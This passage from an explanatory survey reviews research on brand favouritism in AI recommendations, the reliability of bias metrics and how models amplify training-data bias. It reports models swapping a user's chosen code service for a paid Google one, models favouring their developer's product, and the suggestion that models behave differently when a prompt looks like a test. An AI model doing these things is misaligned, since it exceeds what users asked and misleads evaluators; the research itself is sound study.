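The page ranked 3.21 on average under its real name and 3.65 under an invented brand and product name. This 0.44-place gap is a much weaker effect than the one for skincare, probably because the pages gave the models real differences to judge.

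Being recognised seems to matter more than being famous. A lesser-known real brand ranked 0.19 places higher than an invented brand when both had the same invented product name. Replacing the lesser-known brand with a better-known one made no significant difference, though 24 questions may be too few to detect a small effect.

Monaco and colleagues also rewrote the pages to be clearer, more fluent or more authoritative without changing any facts. This improved their rank by only 0.02 places. The clinical trials in the skincare experiment probably worked better because they looked like new evidence.

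### Code, investments and pictures

Programmers often let a model choose the services their software depends on. In *The Invisible Hand*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2025) had seven models write programs for 30 purposes, such as speech recognition and cloud hosting (renting computers over the internet). More than 78% of the speech recognition programs used Google's services. In cloud hosting, over 30% of the programs used Amazon, close to its 32% share of the market, but only 2% used Microsoft Azure, which has a 23% share.

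Sometimes the models replaced a service that the user had already chosen. When one of the researchers asked Gemini 1.5 Flash to fix a program that used Dragonfly, a free tool for processing speech, the model rewrote it to use a paid Google service. The models made such replacements in 2% of 571,057 answers. This is harder to defend as good advice, because the users had asked for help with their code, not for a different service. In a smaller test that deliberately included many prompts that had caused replacements before, telling the models to keep the named service cut the rate from about 30% to 10%.

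Investment advice is harder to interpret. Zhi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing Product Bias in LLM Investment Recommendation*, found that seven models often recommended shares in Apple and Microsoft, and that prompts asking for less biased answers didn't solve the problem. They measured concentration with the Gini index,

*G* = Σ<sub>*i*</sub> (2*i* − *n* − 1) *x*<sub>*i*</sub> / (*n* Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *x*<sub>*i*</sub>),

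where *n* is the number of different products a model recommended and *x*<sub>*i*</sub> is how often it recommended each one, sorted from least to most. The index is 0 if every product appears equally often and close to 1 if a few dominate. The average was above 0.9.

This index can make a model look more biased than it is. If a model recommends ten shares 100 times each, the index is 0. If it also recommends 90 other shares once each, the index rises to 0.82, although the advice has become slightly more varied. Some of the models recommended thousands of different shares, so rare recommendations probably explain part of the high scores.

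Zhi and colleagues also didn't compare companies with equal prospects. Apple and Microsoft are among the largest companies in the world, and an ordinary index fund would hold a lot of both. *Your AI, Not Your View* (2025) similarly found that four models, including DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, significantly preferred larger companies. A preference like this could be favouritism or a cautious investment strategy.

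Image generators can add brands that the user didn't request. In an example from *CIDER* (Shen, Liang and colleagues, 2025), a request for someone working on a laptop in a coffee shop can produce an Apple logo. Basketball shoes may come out as Nikes and a red supercar as a Ferrari. The likely cause is the same kind of co-occurrence that PMI measures, since a photograph captioned "laptop" often shows a logo that the caption doesn't mention.

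The researchers scored the pictures from 0 to 100, where 100 means that no brand is recognisable. Four generators, including Google's Imagen 4, scored between 30 and 32. Adding instructions such as "no logo" raised the scores only to between 34 and 39. However, the researchers chose the 220 prompts to bring out brands, so the scores don't show how often brands appear in response to ordinary requests. They left out OpenAI's DALL-E because its filters often removed branded content, which suggests that developers can limit the problem.

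Newer generators are also better at reproducing brands. In *From Unlearning to UNBRANDING* (2025), a score for the presence of brands rose from 0.49 for Stable Diffusion 1.4 to 0.75 for version 3.5. Some of the prompts named the brand, so part of the increase comes from newer models following instructions better.

### Memory or web search

A chatbot might recommend Nike because the name is common in its training data, because that data contains a lot of praise for Nike, because a web search has just returned pages about Nike, or because Nike has paid for the recommendation. All four causes would produce the same answer, but they call for different remedies.

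Web search is the easiest factor to isolate because researchers can turn it off. Monaco and colleagues did this in a second study, with 80 shopping questions and 19,200 answers from GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Perplexity. They measured a brand's popularity by how often people in Italy looked up its name on Google. A brand with ten times as many lookups appeared in 0.87 more answers per 100 with search off and 0.89 more with search on.

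The models therefore favour popular brands even without a search engine. Search may still influence their recommendations, but its results may favour the same brands because training corpora come largely from the web. When two answers to the same question used more similar searches, they recommended more similar brands.

What a model has learned can also affect what it searches for. When GPT-5.5 answered travel questions, its first search included 45% of the most popular brands it later mentioned, but only 7% of the least popular. In *What Drives AI Citations?*, Chen and Koudas (2026) likewise found that ChatGPT's searches include brands it has already learned about. They collected 143,249 answers about American home internet and found no supporting page for 46% of ChatGPT's brand mentions.

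Monaco and colleagues, by contrast, found that for 95.5% of GPT-5.5's brand mentions, at least one page in the search results named the brand. The studies used different models and markets, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Finding a page that names the brand also doesn't prove that the search caused the recommendation, because the model may have searched for the brand by name.

Lists of cited sources also don't show why a model gave its answer, as Żatuchin (2026) points out in *Cited Web Sources in LLM Answers about Brands*. The study collected 167,551 links from answers about 128 brands. In the largest part of the data, about 18% of the links led to websites associated with the brand, and Wikipedia was the most cited site in 11 of 12 languages. These results do show where companies might want to be visible.

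Search can also weaken favouritism. Chu and Hou added a simple search step that gave the models only the five product descriptions that best matched the request. The real skincare brand never made the top five, so the models never recommended it. Commercial search systems are more complex, but this shows that being famous doesn't help a brand if the search step leaves it out.

### Frequency or praise

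It is harder to separate how often a brand appears in a corpus from how favourably people write about it. Chu and Hou say their experiments can't do this, because a name like CeraVe evokes everything the model has learned about the brand. Zhang and colleagues had no access to the training data, so they used market share as a rough substitute for frequency. But companies that spend a lot on Azure may publish little of their code, so Azure's market share could overstate how often it appears in a corpus.

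*How Language Models Learn Taste* (Parikh, 2026) provides the best evidence that frequency isn't the whole explanation. The study covered 102 models and 42 kinds of product and service. Most models answered Nike when asked to name a running shoe brand, but chose Brooks when asked to recommend one and then pick. The most common answer changed in 26 of the 42 categories, for example from Chrome to Firefox and from Walmart to Aldi.

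During pretraining, one model learned which web browser people recommend separately from which one is famous. When it had to complete a sentence about a well-known browser, it wrote "Chrome" in 10 of 20 attempts. When the sentence recommended a good browser, it wrote "Firefox" in 13 of 20. Nobody has traced how much of the online praise for Firefox came from satisfied users and how much from marketing.

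Parikh's results can be reconciled with the finding that models mention popular brands more often, because Monaco and colleagues counted every brand in an answer, while Parikh counted only the final choice. In Parikh's study, the brand that a model named first still appeared in 83% of its recommendation lists, but it was the final pick only 31% of the time. Brooks is also far better known than an invented brand or a new company.

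Parikh also found a cause beyond the original four. Developers often train a model on pairs of answers so that it learns which one is better. In three open models, this step made them 11 to 24 percentage points more likely to choose the brand that models typically recommend over the one they typically name. The answer pairs hardly mentioned these brands, so the models probably learned a more general preference that also affects which brands they choose. Parikh suspects this preference comes from the other AI models that judged the answers.

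### Paid placement and self-interest

OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026. Chu and Hou report that the advertisements are labelled and appear below the answer, and that OpenAI says they don't influence the answer. In August, OpenAI extended advertising to 31 European markets, according to *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues, 2026).

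None of these studies tests whether advertising changes the recommendations. Advertising can't explain the preferences in the open models that Parikh tested, because researchers can run those models without an advertising system. For ChatGPT, a good test would be to ask the same questions before and after a company starts to advertise, and to compare the answers given to users who see advertisements with those given to users who don't.

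Such a test would have to use the ordinary app. Most studies of commercial models used an API, a connection that lets software send questions directly to a model. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues sent identical shopping questions to ChatGPT's app and its API a fraction of a second apart. On average, the two answers shared only 12% of the websites they cited. For Gemini, the overlap was 15%.

Money can also influence answers without advertising. For example, a contract with the publisher Axel Springer lets ChatGPT use articles from Politico and Business Insider. If those articles review one company's products more often, that company could benefit without paying anyone.

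AI models might also favour their own developers' products. In Parikh's study, Anthropic's models recommended Claude in 92% of their answers about AI assistants, compared with 15% for other companies' models. But Google's models recommended Google Search and Chrome less often than other companies' models did, so models don't favour all of their developers' products. Anthropic may not have intended the preference for Claude, since developers often train their models to know their own name and describe what they can do.

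### Effects on competition

New companies are most at risk from this bias. A brand founded after a model was trained can't appear in its training data, and Monaco and colleagues' results suggest that it would rank lower than an established brand with the same product page. Web search could help if the model used it, but when Parikh gave Claude Opus 5.5 access to it, the model answered questions about all 42 categories without searching.

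The skincare results are more encouraging for a new company with a better product, since a slightly higher rating was often enough to outweigh a famous name. They also show how a dishonest company could gain an advantage by inventing a clinical trial. Chu and Hou suggest that platforms should check such claims.

Users may not notice when a model makes a choice for them. In a small study by Zhang and colleagues, 87% of participants didn't spot that a model had replaced a service in their code. ChatGPT also presents its choices with confidence. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found that 79% of its product recommendations included a phrase such as "my pick", compared with 7% for Gemini.

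Favouritism could also reinforce itself. If models recommend a brand more often, more people may buy it and write about it, and some of that text may end up in the next training corpus. Model-written articles could have the same effect. These studies have measured recommendations, not sales, so the size of any such effect is unknown. A chatbot's recommendations also often change when someone repeats the question, which may spread some of the benefit among several brands.

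Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues report that ChatGPT has counted as a very large online search engine under the EU's Digital Services Act since the end of August 2026. OpenAI must now assess risks to consumers, submit to independent audits and give researchers access to data. These requirements could soon give European regulators better evidence on whether ChatGPT's recommendations favour advertisers.

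## How far can the measurements of bias be trusted?

Two tests of the same model may give very different bias figures, with one much smaller than the other or in the opposite direction. Some tests are intrinsic measures, such as the Word Embedding Association Test, which describe distances between concepts inside a model. Others are extrinsic measures, which describe what a finished system does, such as the difference between the rates at which a hiring tool wrongly rejects qualified women and qualified men.

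### Internal distances and actual behaviour

Much early work on reducing bias assumed that a model with fairer distances would produce fairer systems. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) tested this assumption in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*. They trained word embeddings with word2vec and a similar program, fastText, and made them more or less stereotyped, either by removing certain sentences from the training text or by moving words such as "she" and "housekeeper" closer together or further apart after training. They then ran the association test on each version of the embeddings and built that version into a working system.

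One system identified whom a pronoun refers to. In "The nurse treated the farmer because she was screaming", "she" is the farmer, but a system that expects farmers to be men may choose the nurse. The extrinsic measure is how much better the system does on sentences that fit the stereotype than on those that contradict it. Other systems detected hate speech in English or Spanish tweets, and the team checked whether they worked equally well for tweets targeting different groups, such as women and men.

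Across hundreds of models, no relationship between the two measures held in every setting. In the pronoun task, they were moderately correlated for word2vec embeddings but uncorrelated for fastText embeddings. The choice of embedding program could also reverse the bias. With unaltered embeddings, the English hate-speech detector built on fastText was 10 points more precise for tweets attacking men than for those attacking women, while the one built on word2vec was 4 points less precise for tweets attacking men.

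An inspector who certifies models by measuring only the distances between their word vectors could approve a model whose applications treat people unequally, or a "debiased" version that changes nothing for users. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues warn of a "false sense of security" and recommend testing each application directly.

Part of the disagreement arose because the tests measured different biases. Katô and Miyao (2024) point out in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* that one of the association tests was about school subjects, while the pronoun task was about jobs. When they used the same jobs in both, the correlation rose to between 0.83 and 0.91. For hate speech, it stayed between −0.23 and 0.33 even with matched words. In the pronoun task, there was still a performance gap of about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 when the association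 score was zero. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) also found that a strong correlation disappeared when the two measures used different datasets.

Short tests of bias may be a poor guide to how chat models behave. *Bias in Language Models* (2024) compared seven models' results on these tests with their results on longer writing tasks, such as bedtime stories. The model that appeared least biased on the short tests was no more likely than a randomly chosen one to be the least biased on the writing tasks.

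*Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) tested eight recent models on Chilean surnames. Seven clearly linked upper-class surnames with elite schools and universities more than they did common surnames, by 7 to 62 percentage points. But when the models scored applications that were otherwise identical, the surname made almost no difference to five models' scores, and the other three models showed no consistent preference for upper-class names. The strength of a model's association hardly predicted the surname's effect on its decisions (*r* = 0.20), although eight models are too few to estimate this well. The applications contained plenty of relevant evidence, so a surname might matter more when a model has less information.

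### Faulty test questions

StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used tests, give a model pairs of sentences and check whether it assigns a higher probability to the more stereotypical one. In 2021, Su Lin Blodgett and colleagues examined both, along with two pronoun tests, Winogender and WinoBias. According to *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* (2023), they found items in which the stereotype or whom it harms is unclear, and others that change the social group in an inconsistent or irrelevant way. In one StereoSet pair about Ethiopia, it is unclear how preferring either sentence would show racial bias.

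*CrowS-Pairs* (2020) reports that people who checked samples from both sentence tests accepted 80% of the CrowS-Pairs items and 62% of the StereoSet items. If the other 38% of StereoSet were meaningless and a model chose at random on them, it would score only 81% even if it preferred the stereotype on all the rest. CrowS-Pairs now carries a warning about its reliability, but researchers still use StereoSet. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) uses 2,123 pairs from it, of which only 78 concern religion. With 78 pairs, chance alone can move a percentage by 10 points.

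### Clues in the background

Tests that use photographs have another problem, because women and men tend to appear in different settings. Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues (2025) examined four popular photo collections in *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks*. A simple program given only a list of the objects in each picture predicted the person's gender correctly 71% to 81% of the time. A model that reacts to objects such as a tennis racket could therefore appear to be reacting to gender.

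To see how much this matters, the researchers shifted the hue of the pictures, changed the lighting, blacked out some of the objects or blurred the background. They then asked vision-language models questions such as "Is this person selfish?" and compared how often the answer was "yes" for men and for women. If *M* is the original gap and *M*′ the gap after the change, the shift is

Δ = 100 × |(*M* − *M*′) / *M*|.

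For CLIP-type models, *M* measures the imbalance between men and women in search results. Even the mildest changes could shift the scores considerably.

| Mild change to the picture | Shift in models that answer questions | Shift in CLIP-type models |
|---|---|---|
| Lighting | 0.2–6% | 0.4–3% |
| Hue | 0.2–23% | 0.5–1.2% |
| 10% of objects blacked out | 1–49% | 3–22% |
| Background blurred | 6–175% | 4–43% |

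Lighting differed little between pictures of women and men in most of the collections, and changing it had the smallest effect on question-answering models. This supports the explanation that the models were using clues linked to gender. The changes also affected how the models ranked against each other. Removing objects from the pictures moved Qwen2-VL from least biased to second most biased.

The largest percentage shifts need careful interpretation because the formula doesn't distinguish between a gap that grows and one that reverses. A shift of 175% could turn a gap of 1 percentage point into 2.75 points, or into 0.75 points in the opposite direction. Hirota and colleagues left out only gaps below half a percentage point, so some of the large shifts may be small in absolute terms. A bias that comes from backgrounds can still harm women if they appear in those settings more often. The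 experiment mainly shows that the original score doesn't identify what the model is reacting to.

Hirota and colleagues recommend publishing each bias score with its sensitivity to such changes. In their example, a gap of 0.05 that shifts by 10% is more trustworthy than a gap of 0.03 that shifts by 50%. But a 50% increase would only raise 0.03 to 0.045, so the model with the more stable score isn't necessarily less biased.

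### Models that cannot do the task

A model can also look fair or biased because it can't do the task it is being tested on. VisoGender gives models photographs of people at work and has them choose between captions such as "the doctor and his patient" and "the doctor and her patient". The bias score is the model's accuracy for male workers minus its accuracy for female workers. Guessing at random would give a perfect score of zero, while always choosing "her" would give −1.

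In *Improving Bias Metrics in Vision-Language Models by Addressing Inherent Model Disabilities* (2024), Darur, Gouravarapu and colleagues used the photographs that show one man and one woman, where a model has to work out which is the doctor. They added a hint to the caption, such as "the doctor on the left".

| Model | Gap without hint | Gap with hint | Accuracy without hint | Accuracy with hint |
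|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | −0.37 | −0.20 | 38% | 48% |
| BLIP2 | −0.28 | +0.28 | 61% | 56% |
| PaliGemma | +0.01 | −0.26 | 44% | 36% |

PaliGemma looked almost unbiased without the hint, but it was right less than half the time. Darur and colleagues conclude that the usual test probably exaggerates CLIP's bias. However, the hint made two of these models less accurate and left CLIP's accuracy close to chance, so the gaps measured with the hint may not be better estimates. On an easier task, CLIP only had to locate the person who matched a word such as "doctor". It succeeded for 77% of the men and 63% of the women, a gap in the opposite direction.

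### Wording and answer format

Small differences in wording can change a model's answers, but some of this variation is random. *BiAxisBias* (2026) tested eight models with five equivalent versions of each question, and 17.1% of the answers changed at least once. In a smaller comparison, three different wordings changed 10.5% of answers, while asking the same question three times changed 6.3%. The ranking of the models mostly stayed the same.

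Prompts that mention gender can have a larger effect. *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* (Gao and Kreiss, 2025) measured which pronouns six open models linked with features such as a moustache or long hair. When the prompt mentioned gender or looked more like a test, "they" became more likely and "he" less likely. In most models, about half of the probability moved from one pronoun to another on average. Gao and Kreiss suggest that models may behave differently when a prompt resembles a test. But asking for a "gendered pronoun" instead of a "word" also changes the question, which could explain some of the shift.

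Measured bias also depends on the answer format. Multiple choice is popular partly because software can score it without another model, according to *Social Bias Benchmark for Generation* (2025). BBQ, a common multiple-choice test, might describe a boy and a girl in a maths class and ask who is bad at maths. If the text doesn't say, the correct answer is "unknown". Merzlyakova, Padó and Weeber (2026), in *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, gave three small models 360 BBQ questions in several formats. Mistral 7B was the most biased of the three in multiple choice but the least biased when it answered in its own words. Refusals may explain part of this, because the scoring treats them as "unknown". On rating scales, strong answers for and against stereotypes cancelled out, so the average could be close to zero.

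A near-zero bias score can also hide other patterns. According to *Seeing Is Locating* (2026), GPT-6 Luna had almost no measured social bias because it rated people in nearly every place around 5.0 on a scale from 0 to 9.9. Yet in nearly every version of the test, it tended to give lower intelligence ratings to people in places with higher infant mortality.

Measured bias depends on whether a model is asked about people one at a time or asked to choose between them. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a school that needs a maths teacher. A model might say "yes" both to hiring Mary and to hiring James, but still prefer one when it has to choose. In one of the paper's tests, Llama 3.1 70B showed almost no gender preference when it judged people separately, but chose the woman about 88% of the time in direct comparisons. The difference disappeared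 when the text contained enough information to answer the question. Adding a neutral option didn't solve the problem, because the remaining choices were still skewed. A tool that ranks applicants needs a comparison test, while one that checks each applicant against fixed requirements needs separate questions.

### Labels for race and gender

Researchers rarely know how the people in web photographs describe themselves, so annotators usually judge gender or race by appearance. The photo tests by Hirota and colleagues and by Darur and colleagues use only two gender categories. For text, Katô and Miyao used software that estimates from a tweet's wording whether it sounds white or African American, so their racial comparison is between ways of writing, and the writers' actual race is unknown.

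Random labelling errors make a gap look smaller. If 10% of the people in each of two equally large groups have the wrong label, a true difference of 20 percentage points will appear as 16. Errors that follow a stereotype are worse. If annotators assume that a surgeon in a mask is a man, a model that makes the same assumption will score better on the test.

### Results that hold up

Most of these problems affect the size of a bias or the ranking of models more than the direction of the bias. In *BanglaBBQ* (2026), a version of BBQ for Bangladesh, GPT-4.1-mini's score in English ranged from 0.264 to 0.475 across three wordings, but every model's answers leaned towards the stereotype under all three. *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026) found that details about a person shifted models' answers against that person more often than in their favour. This held in 16 of 18 combinations of model and new wording.

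Agreement between different methods is even stronger evidence. The link between men and careers appears both in word embeddings and in image models trained without captions, so a badly written sentence pair can't explain it. Agreement is weaker evidence when the tests share a weakness, such as relying on the same American job statistics.

Experiments that change only one thing avoid many of the other objections. Winogender changes only the gendered word in a sentence, and Abdullah X changed only the surname on an application, so differences in background or qualifications can't explain the results. But the results still depend on what is compared. Qwen 3.7 Max scored applications with upper-class surnames 2.74 points lower than applications without a name, but it also scored those with common surnames 3.28 points lower and those with rare surnames 5.81 points lower. It was therefore probably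 reacting to the presence of a name, not showing bias against the upper class. Synonyms or extra adjectives can also change Winogender scores considerably, so even a well-controlled experiment may not give a reliable figure for other sentences.

Anyone who comes across a bias figure can check the following:

- whether it describes distances inside the model, answers to test questions or decisions in a real task
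- whether the model could do the task, and what score random guessing would get
- what the researchers compared the result with, and whether anything else differed between the groups
- whether the result holds with other wordings and answer formats
- how the test counted refusals and neutral answers
- who assigned the race or gender labels, and on what evidence
- how large the gap is in absolute terms, and how many questions it rests on

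## Do models copy the bias in their data or exaggerate it?

A model copies a bias if its output is as skewed as its training corpus, and amplifies it if its output is more skewed. If 70% of the cooks in a corpus are women, an image generator copies the bias if 70% of the cooks it draws are women, and amplifies it if 90% are. To find out which is happening, researchers have to measure the same bias in the corpus and in the model. Most developers keep their corpora private, so much of the evidence comes from LAION's public collections and the models trained on them.

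### Who appears in LAION-400M

Captions often don't mention whether a picture shows a man or a woman, so audits that rely on text miss a lot. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, labelled the people in the pictures instead. Detection software drew a box around every person it found, and the team dropped boxes with a side shorter than 30 pixels because software can't reliably judge gender in pictures that small. That left about 200 million boxes in 108 million pictures.

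Three vision-language models then labelled a sample of the boxes as female, male, mixed or unclear. The team trained a smaller classifier on the boxes where the models agreed, and used it to label the rest. The classifier was 95% and 90% accurate on two other photo collections with human labels.

About 42% of the boxes showed men and 35% showed women. White people appeared in about 28%, four times as many as the next largest group, Black people. More than half of the boxes gave no clear sign of race or ethnicity.

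Girrbach and colleagues also looked at the pictures whose captions contained any of 63 words related to crime. They compared each group's share of these pictures with its share of the whole dataset.

| Group | Change in share when the caption has a crime word |
|---|---|
| Men | +57% |
| Middle Eastern | +206% |
| Black | +51% |
| Southeast Asian | +20% |
| Latino | +19% |
| South Asian | +13% |
| White | −22% |
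| East Asian | −22% |

An increase of 206% means about three times the usual share, so a group that appears in 4% of pictures overall would appear in about 12% of those with crime words in their captions. The list of crime words includes "arrest", "homicide" and "battery", so a picture might show a police officer, a victim or someone holding a power tool rather than a criminal. But CLIP learns from the whole picture and the whole caption, so it could associate a group with crime even if most of the people shown were victims.

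The captions also differed in tone. Among captions that weren't neutral, 33% of those with men were negative, compared with 21% of those with women. The negative share was highest for Middle Eastern people, at 40%.

To find broader themes, Girrbach and colleagues had a vision-language model describe each person, then calculated the pointwise mutual information (PMI) between groups and topics. Weapons and the military were among the topics most closely linked with Middle Eastern men, while ageing was linked with white men and pregnancy with white women. They take the link between white people and such general topics as a sign that white people are the default in the dataset. However, because a model wrote the descriptions, some of these links may reflect its biases rather than LAION's pictures.

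### Comparing the corpus with the models

With these labels, the team could test whether the gender balance in the corpus predicts a model's gender bias. They used two lists of words for people, including the social categories from Guilbeault and colleagues' study of online images. After they removed words that appeared fewer than 100 times in LAION-400M, 2,261 of those categories remained.

For a category such as "sailor", they took every picture with that word in the caption that showed only women or only men. The share showing women was the score for the data. The score for a CLIP model was

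*d*(*c*) = [mean<sub>*x*∈*F*</sub> cos(*x*, *c*) − mean<sub>*y*∈*M*</sub> cos(*y*, *c*)] / SD<sub>*w*∈*F*∪*M*</sub> cos(*w*, *c*),

where *c* is the category and *F* and *M* are sets of pictures of women and men. This resembles the formula in the Word Embedding Association Test, and a positive score means that the word is closer to the pictures of women. For two versions of Stable Diffusion, the score was simply the share of women among 100 generated pictures of each category.

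The researchers drew the straight line that best predicted the model's scores from the data's scores, and measured the fit with

*R*² = 1 − Σ(actual − predicted)² / Σ(actual − average)².

An *R*² of 1 means the line predicts every category exactly, and 0 means it does no better than guessing the average each time. For CLIP, *R*² was between 0.57 and 0.71, depending on which photographs the team used to represent women and men. For Stable Diffusion, it was 0.63 and 0.64. Fitting a curve instead of a straight line raised *R*² by only 0.01 to 0.03.

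The claim that co-occurrence in the data predicts 60 to 70% of gender bias comes from these results. The percentage refers to differences between categories, such as a model linking "sailor" with men more strongly than it links "client" with them. It doesn't mean that 60 to 70% of the bias comes from the data and the rest from the model. The remainder could come from labelling errors or from indirect associations in the corpus, such as midwives being associated with "she" through nurses.

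A good linear fit also doesn't show whether a model copies bias or exaggerates it. Suppose women make up 40%, 50% and 60% of the pictures for three jobs in the corpus, and 20%, 50% and 80% of the pictures a generator makes for those jobs. A straight line fits these points perfectly (*R*² = 1), although the generator has tripled every departure from an even split.

The study has other limits. Software assigned the labels from people's appearance, using only two genders, so they don't record how people identify. In a check of 648 pictures, the classifier and the human annotators never confused men with women, but the classifier sometimes guessed from clothing when a person was mostly hidden. If CLIP makes the same guesses, shared mistakes could explain some of the correlation. The results for race were inconclusive because too few of the categories appeared often enough with people who weren't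 white.

The researchers also found only a correlation, not a cause, because they didn't retrain any models on altered data. The Stable Diffusion models were trained on parts of LAION-5B, not on LAION-400M, yet the fit was about as good as for CLIP. Counts from one web collection may predict the bias of a model trained on another simply because the two collections are alike. *Position* (2026), which calls for more research on the training process, points out that no theory yet predicts which changes to the data would produce a chosen behaviour.

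### How a majority becomes everyone

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, introduced a widely used measure of amplification. They tested systems that name the activity in a photograph and the people or objects involved. For an activity *o* and a gender *g*, the bias score is

*b*(*o*, *g*) = *c*(*o*, *g*) / Σ<sub>*g*′</sub> *c*(*o*, *g*′),

where *c* counts how often the two occur together. Amplification is the score in the system's predictions minus the score in the training data, for whichever gender was in the majority. In the training data, 66% of the people cooking were women. In the predictions for new photographs, 84% were, an amplification of 18 percentage points.

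Cooking was an extreme case. Amplification averaged 5.0 points across 212 activities and 3.6 points across 66 kinds of object in another photo collection. Fewer than half of the activities showed any amplification. It tended to be larger when the training data was more skewed, averaging 7.2 points for activities in which one gender made up more than 70%.

A system can amplify a bias even if it has learned the frequencies in the corpus perfectly. Suppose smoke hides the cook in 100 photographs, and 70 of the cooks are women. The best estimate for each photograph is a 70% chance that the cook is a woman. If the system must give one answer and picks the most likely one, it labels all 100 cooks as women, which raises the share of women from 70% to 100%. If it chose labels at random with the right probabilities, it would label about 70 cooks as women, but only about 58% of its labels would be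 correct (0.7² + 0.3²), compared with 70% if it always chose "woman". Developers who want the highest accuracy therefore have a reason to choose the rule that exaggerates the bias.

The effect is smaller when the system can see some of the cooks clearly.

| Photographs in which the cook is clearly visible | "Woman" answers, picking the likeliest | "Woman" answers, random with the right probabilities |
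|---|---|---|
| 100% | 70% | 70% |
| 50% | 85% | 70% |
| 0% | 100% | 70% |

This could explain much of what Zhao and colleagues found. Their system named the activity and a participant correctly only about 24% of the time, so many of the photographs must have been difficult to classify. The researchers also reduced amplification without retraining the system, by changing only how it chose its final answers. The new rule was meant to keep the gender ratio for each activity within five percentage points of the ratio in the training data. On the test photographs, amplification fell by 40.5% for activities and 47.5% for objects, with almost no loss of accuracy. But this method is designed only to restore the original skew, so women would still make up about two-thirds of the cooks.

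Language models can exaggerate in the same way. A model that gives "she" a probability of 80% after "the nurse said that" will write "she" every time if it always picks the likeliest word. Many systems choose words at random but use a setting called temperature to favour likely ones. At a temperature of 0.5, the model squares each probability and rescales the results, which turns 70% into about 84%.

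A model can also exaggerate bias by making different errors for different groups. *BRIDGE the Gap* (2026) studies software that marks students' answers, including answers from students still learning English. Suppose human markers give high scores to 60% of native speakers and 45% of learners, a gap of 15 points. Among native speakers, the software wrongly gives high scores to another 8% and misses 3% who deserved them. Among learners, it wrongly gives high scores to another 3% and misses 8%. It therefore gives high scores to 65% of native speakers and 40% of learners, which widens the gap to 25 points. According to the paper, this pattern is likely when learners are scarce in the training data, because training then puts less weight on scoring them accurately.

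*BRIDGE the Gap* measures only how a student's group affects the predicted score. The older measure counts activities and genders together, so it can't show whether a system mistook a man for a woman because he was cooking, or mistook some other activity for cooking because a woman was doing it.

### Prompts and captions

Image generators start from random noise and can draw a different person each time, so picking the most likely answer doesn't directly explain their behaviour. In *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023) asked why a model that learns to fit its data would exaggerate the bias in that data. They compared Stable Diffusion's pictures of 62 occupations with LAION pictures whose captions named the same occupations.

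The measure was the distance from an even split in the generated pictures minus the distance in the training pictures:

*A* = |*G* − 50| − |*T* − 50|,

where *G* and *T* are the percentages of women. Women made up 25% of the engineers in the training pictures but only 10% of those the model drew, which gives an amplification of 15 points. The average across all occupations was 12.57 points.

But the prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer", never mentioned gender, while about 60% of the training captions did. People mention gender more often when it is unusual for the job. For example, 68% of the captions for female mechanics mentioned it, compared with 30% of those for male mechanics. Women made up 40% of the engineers in pictures whose captions mentioned gender, but only 10% in pictures whose captions didn't. The model's own pictures of engineers also showed women 10% of the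 time. The model seems to have learned that a caption saying just "engineer" usually goes with a picture of a man.

Some occupation words also had different meanings in the captions and the generated images. In captions, "president" often meant the head of a company or club, but the model usually drew a national leader. Seshadri and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with captions closer to the prompts.

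| What the researchers compared | Average amplification (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Prompts with any caption naming the occupation | 12.57 |
| Prompts with captions that don't mention gender | 8.66 |
| Prompts with the most similar captions | 6.76 |
| Prompts with similar captions that don't mention gender | 4.35 |
| Captions used as the prompts | 0.68 |

The last figure understates amplification, because many of those captions specify a man or a woman and the model nearly always generates the gender specified. For captions that don't mention gender, amplification was 2.05 points. Some of the amplification in the main comparison also remains unexplained. With similar captions that don't mention gender, it was only 1.11 points for the prompt asking for a face but 8.72 points for the one asking for "a portrait photo". Part of the unexplained amplification could come from the CLIP model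 that Stable Diffusion uses to process prompts, since OpenAI trained that model on private data.

Much of the apparent amplification therefore comes from how the data and the output are compared, rather than from the model. This matters little to someone who types "engineer" and gets men in nine pictures out of ten, but it matters to a developer trying to fix the problem. Adding pictures of female engineers might not help much if all their captions say "female engineer".

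*Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) argues that studies typically find stronger biases in language models' output than in their training data or in the people who wrote it. It also says that models have biases that are unlikely to come from the data, such as a preference for text written by language models over text written by people.

For chat models, however, it is hard to show that the output exaggerates bias in the corpus. Outsiders usually can't count what is in a private corpus, and comparing the model with people doesn't show what the corpus contains. Later training can also add preferences that the web data didn't contain, as Parikh found with brands.

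The same paper warns that people who work with AI tend to adopt its biases, and that their decisions and writing then become training data for the next model. How quickly the bias would grow depends partly on how much each model exaggerates it. If each generation of models added 12 points, an occupation that is 70% male would be almost entirely male after three generations, whereas this would take many more generations at one or two points each.

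### Does more data help?

If a caption dataset grows tenfold but keeps the same mix of content, an ideal model would learn the same bias from it. More data can help if the new material is different, or if the smaller dataset had too few examples of something. It didn't help OpenCLIP models learn to tell whether a mug is on or under a table, because the captions left this out at every dataset size.

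In *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling*, Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues (2024) tested how dataset size affects racial bias in 14 OpenCLIP models, some trained on LAION-400M and others on the 2.3 billion English pairs from LAION-5B. The models labelled 597 portraits. The people in them had stated their own race and gender, and all had neutral expressions and wore identical grey T-shirts. The eight possible labels were "human being", "criminal", "thief", "suspicious person", "animal" and three kinds of ape. The table gives the percentage of men whom three of the model designs labelled "criminal", first for the smaller dataset and then for the larger one.

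| Model design | Black men | Latino men | White men | Asian men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
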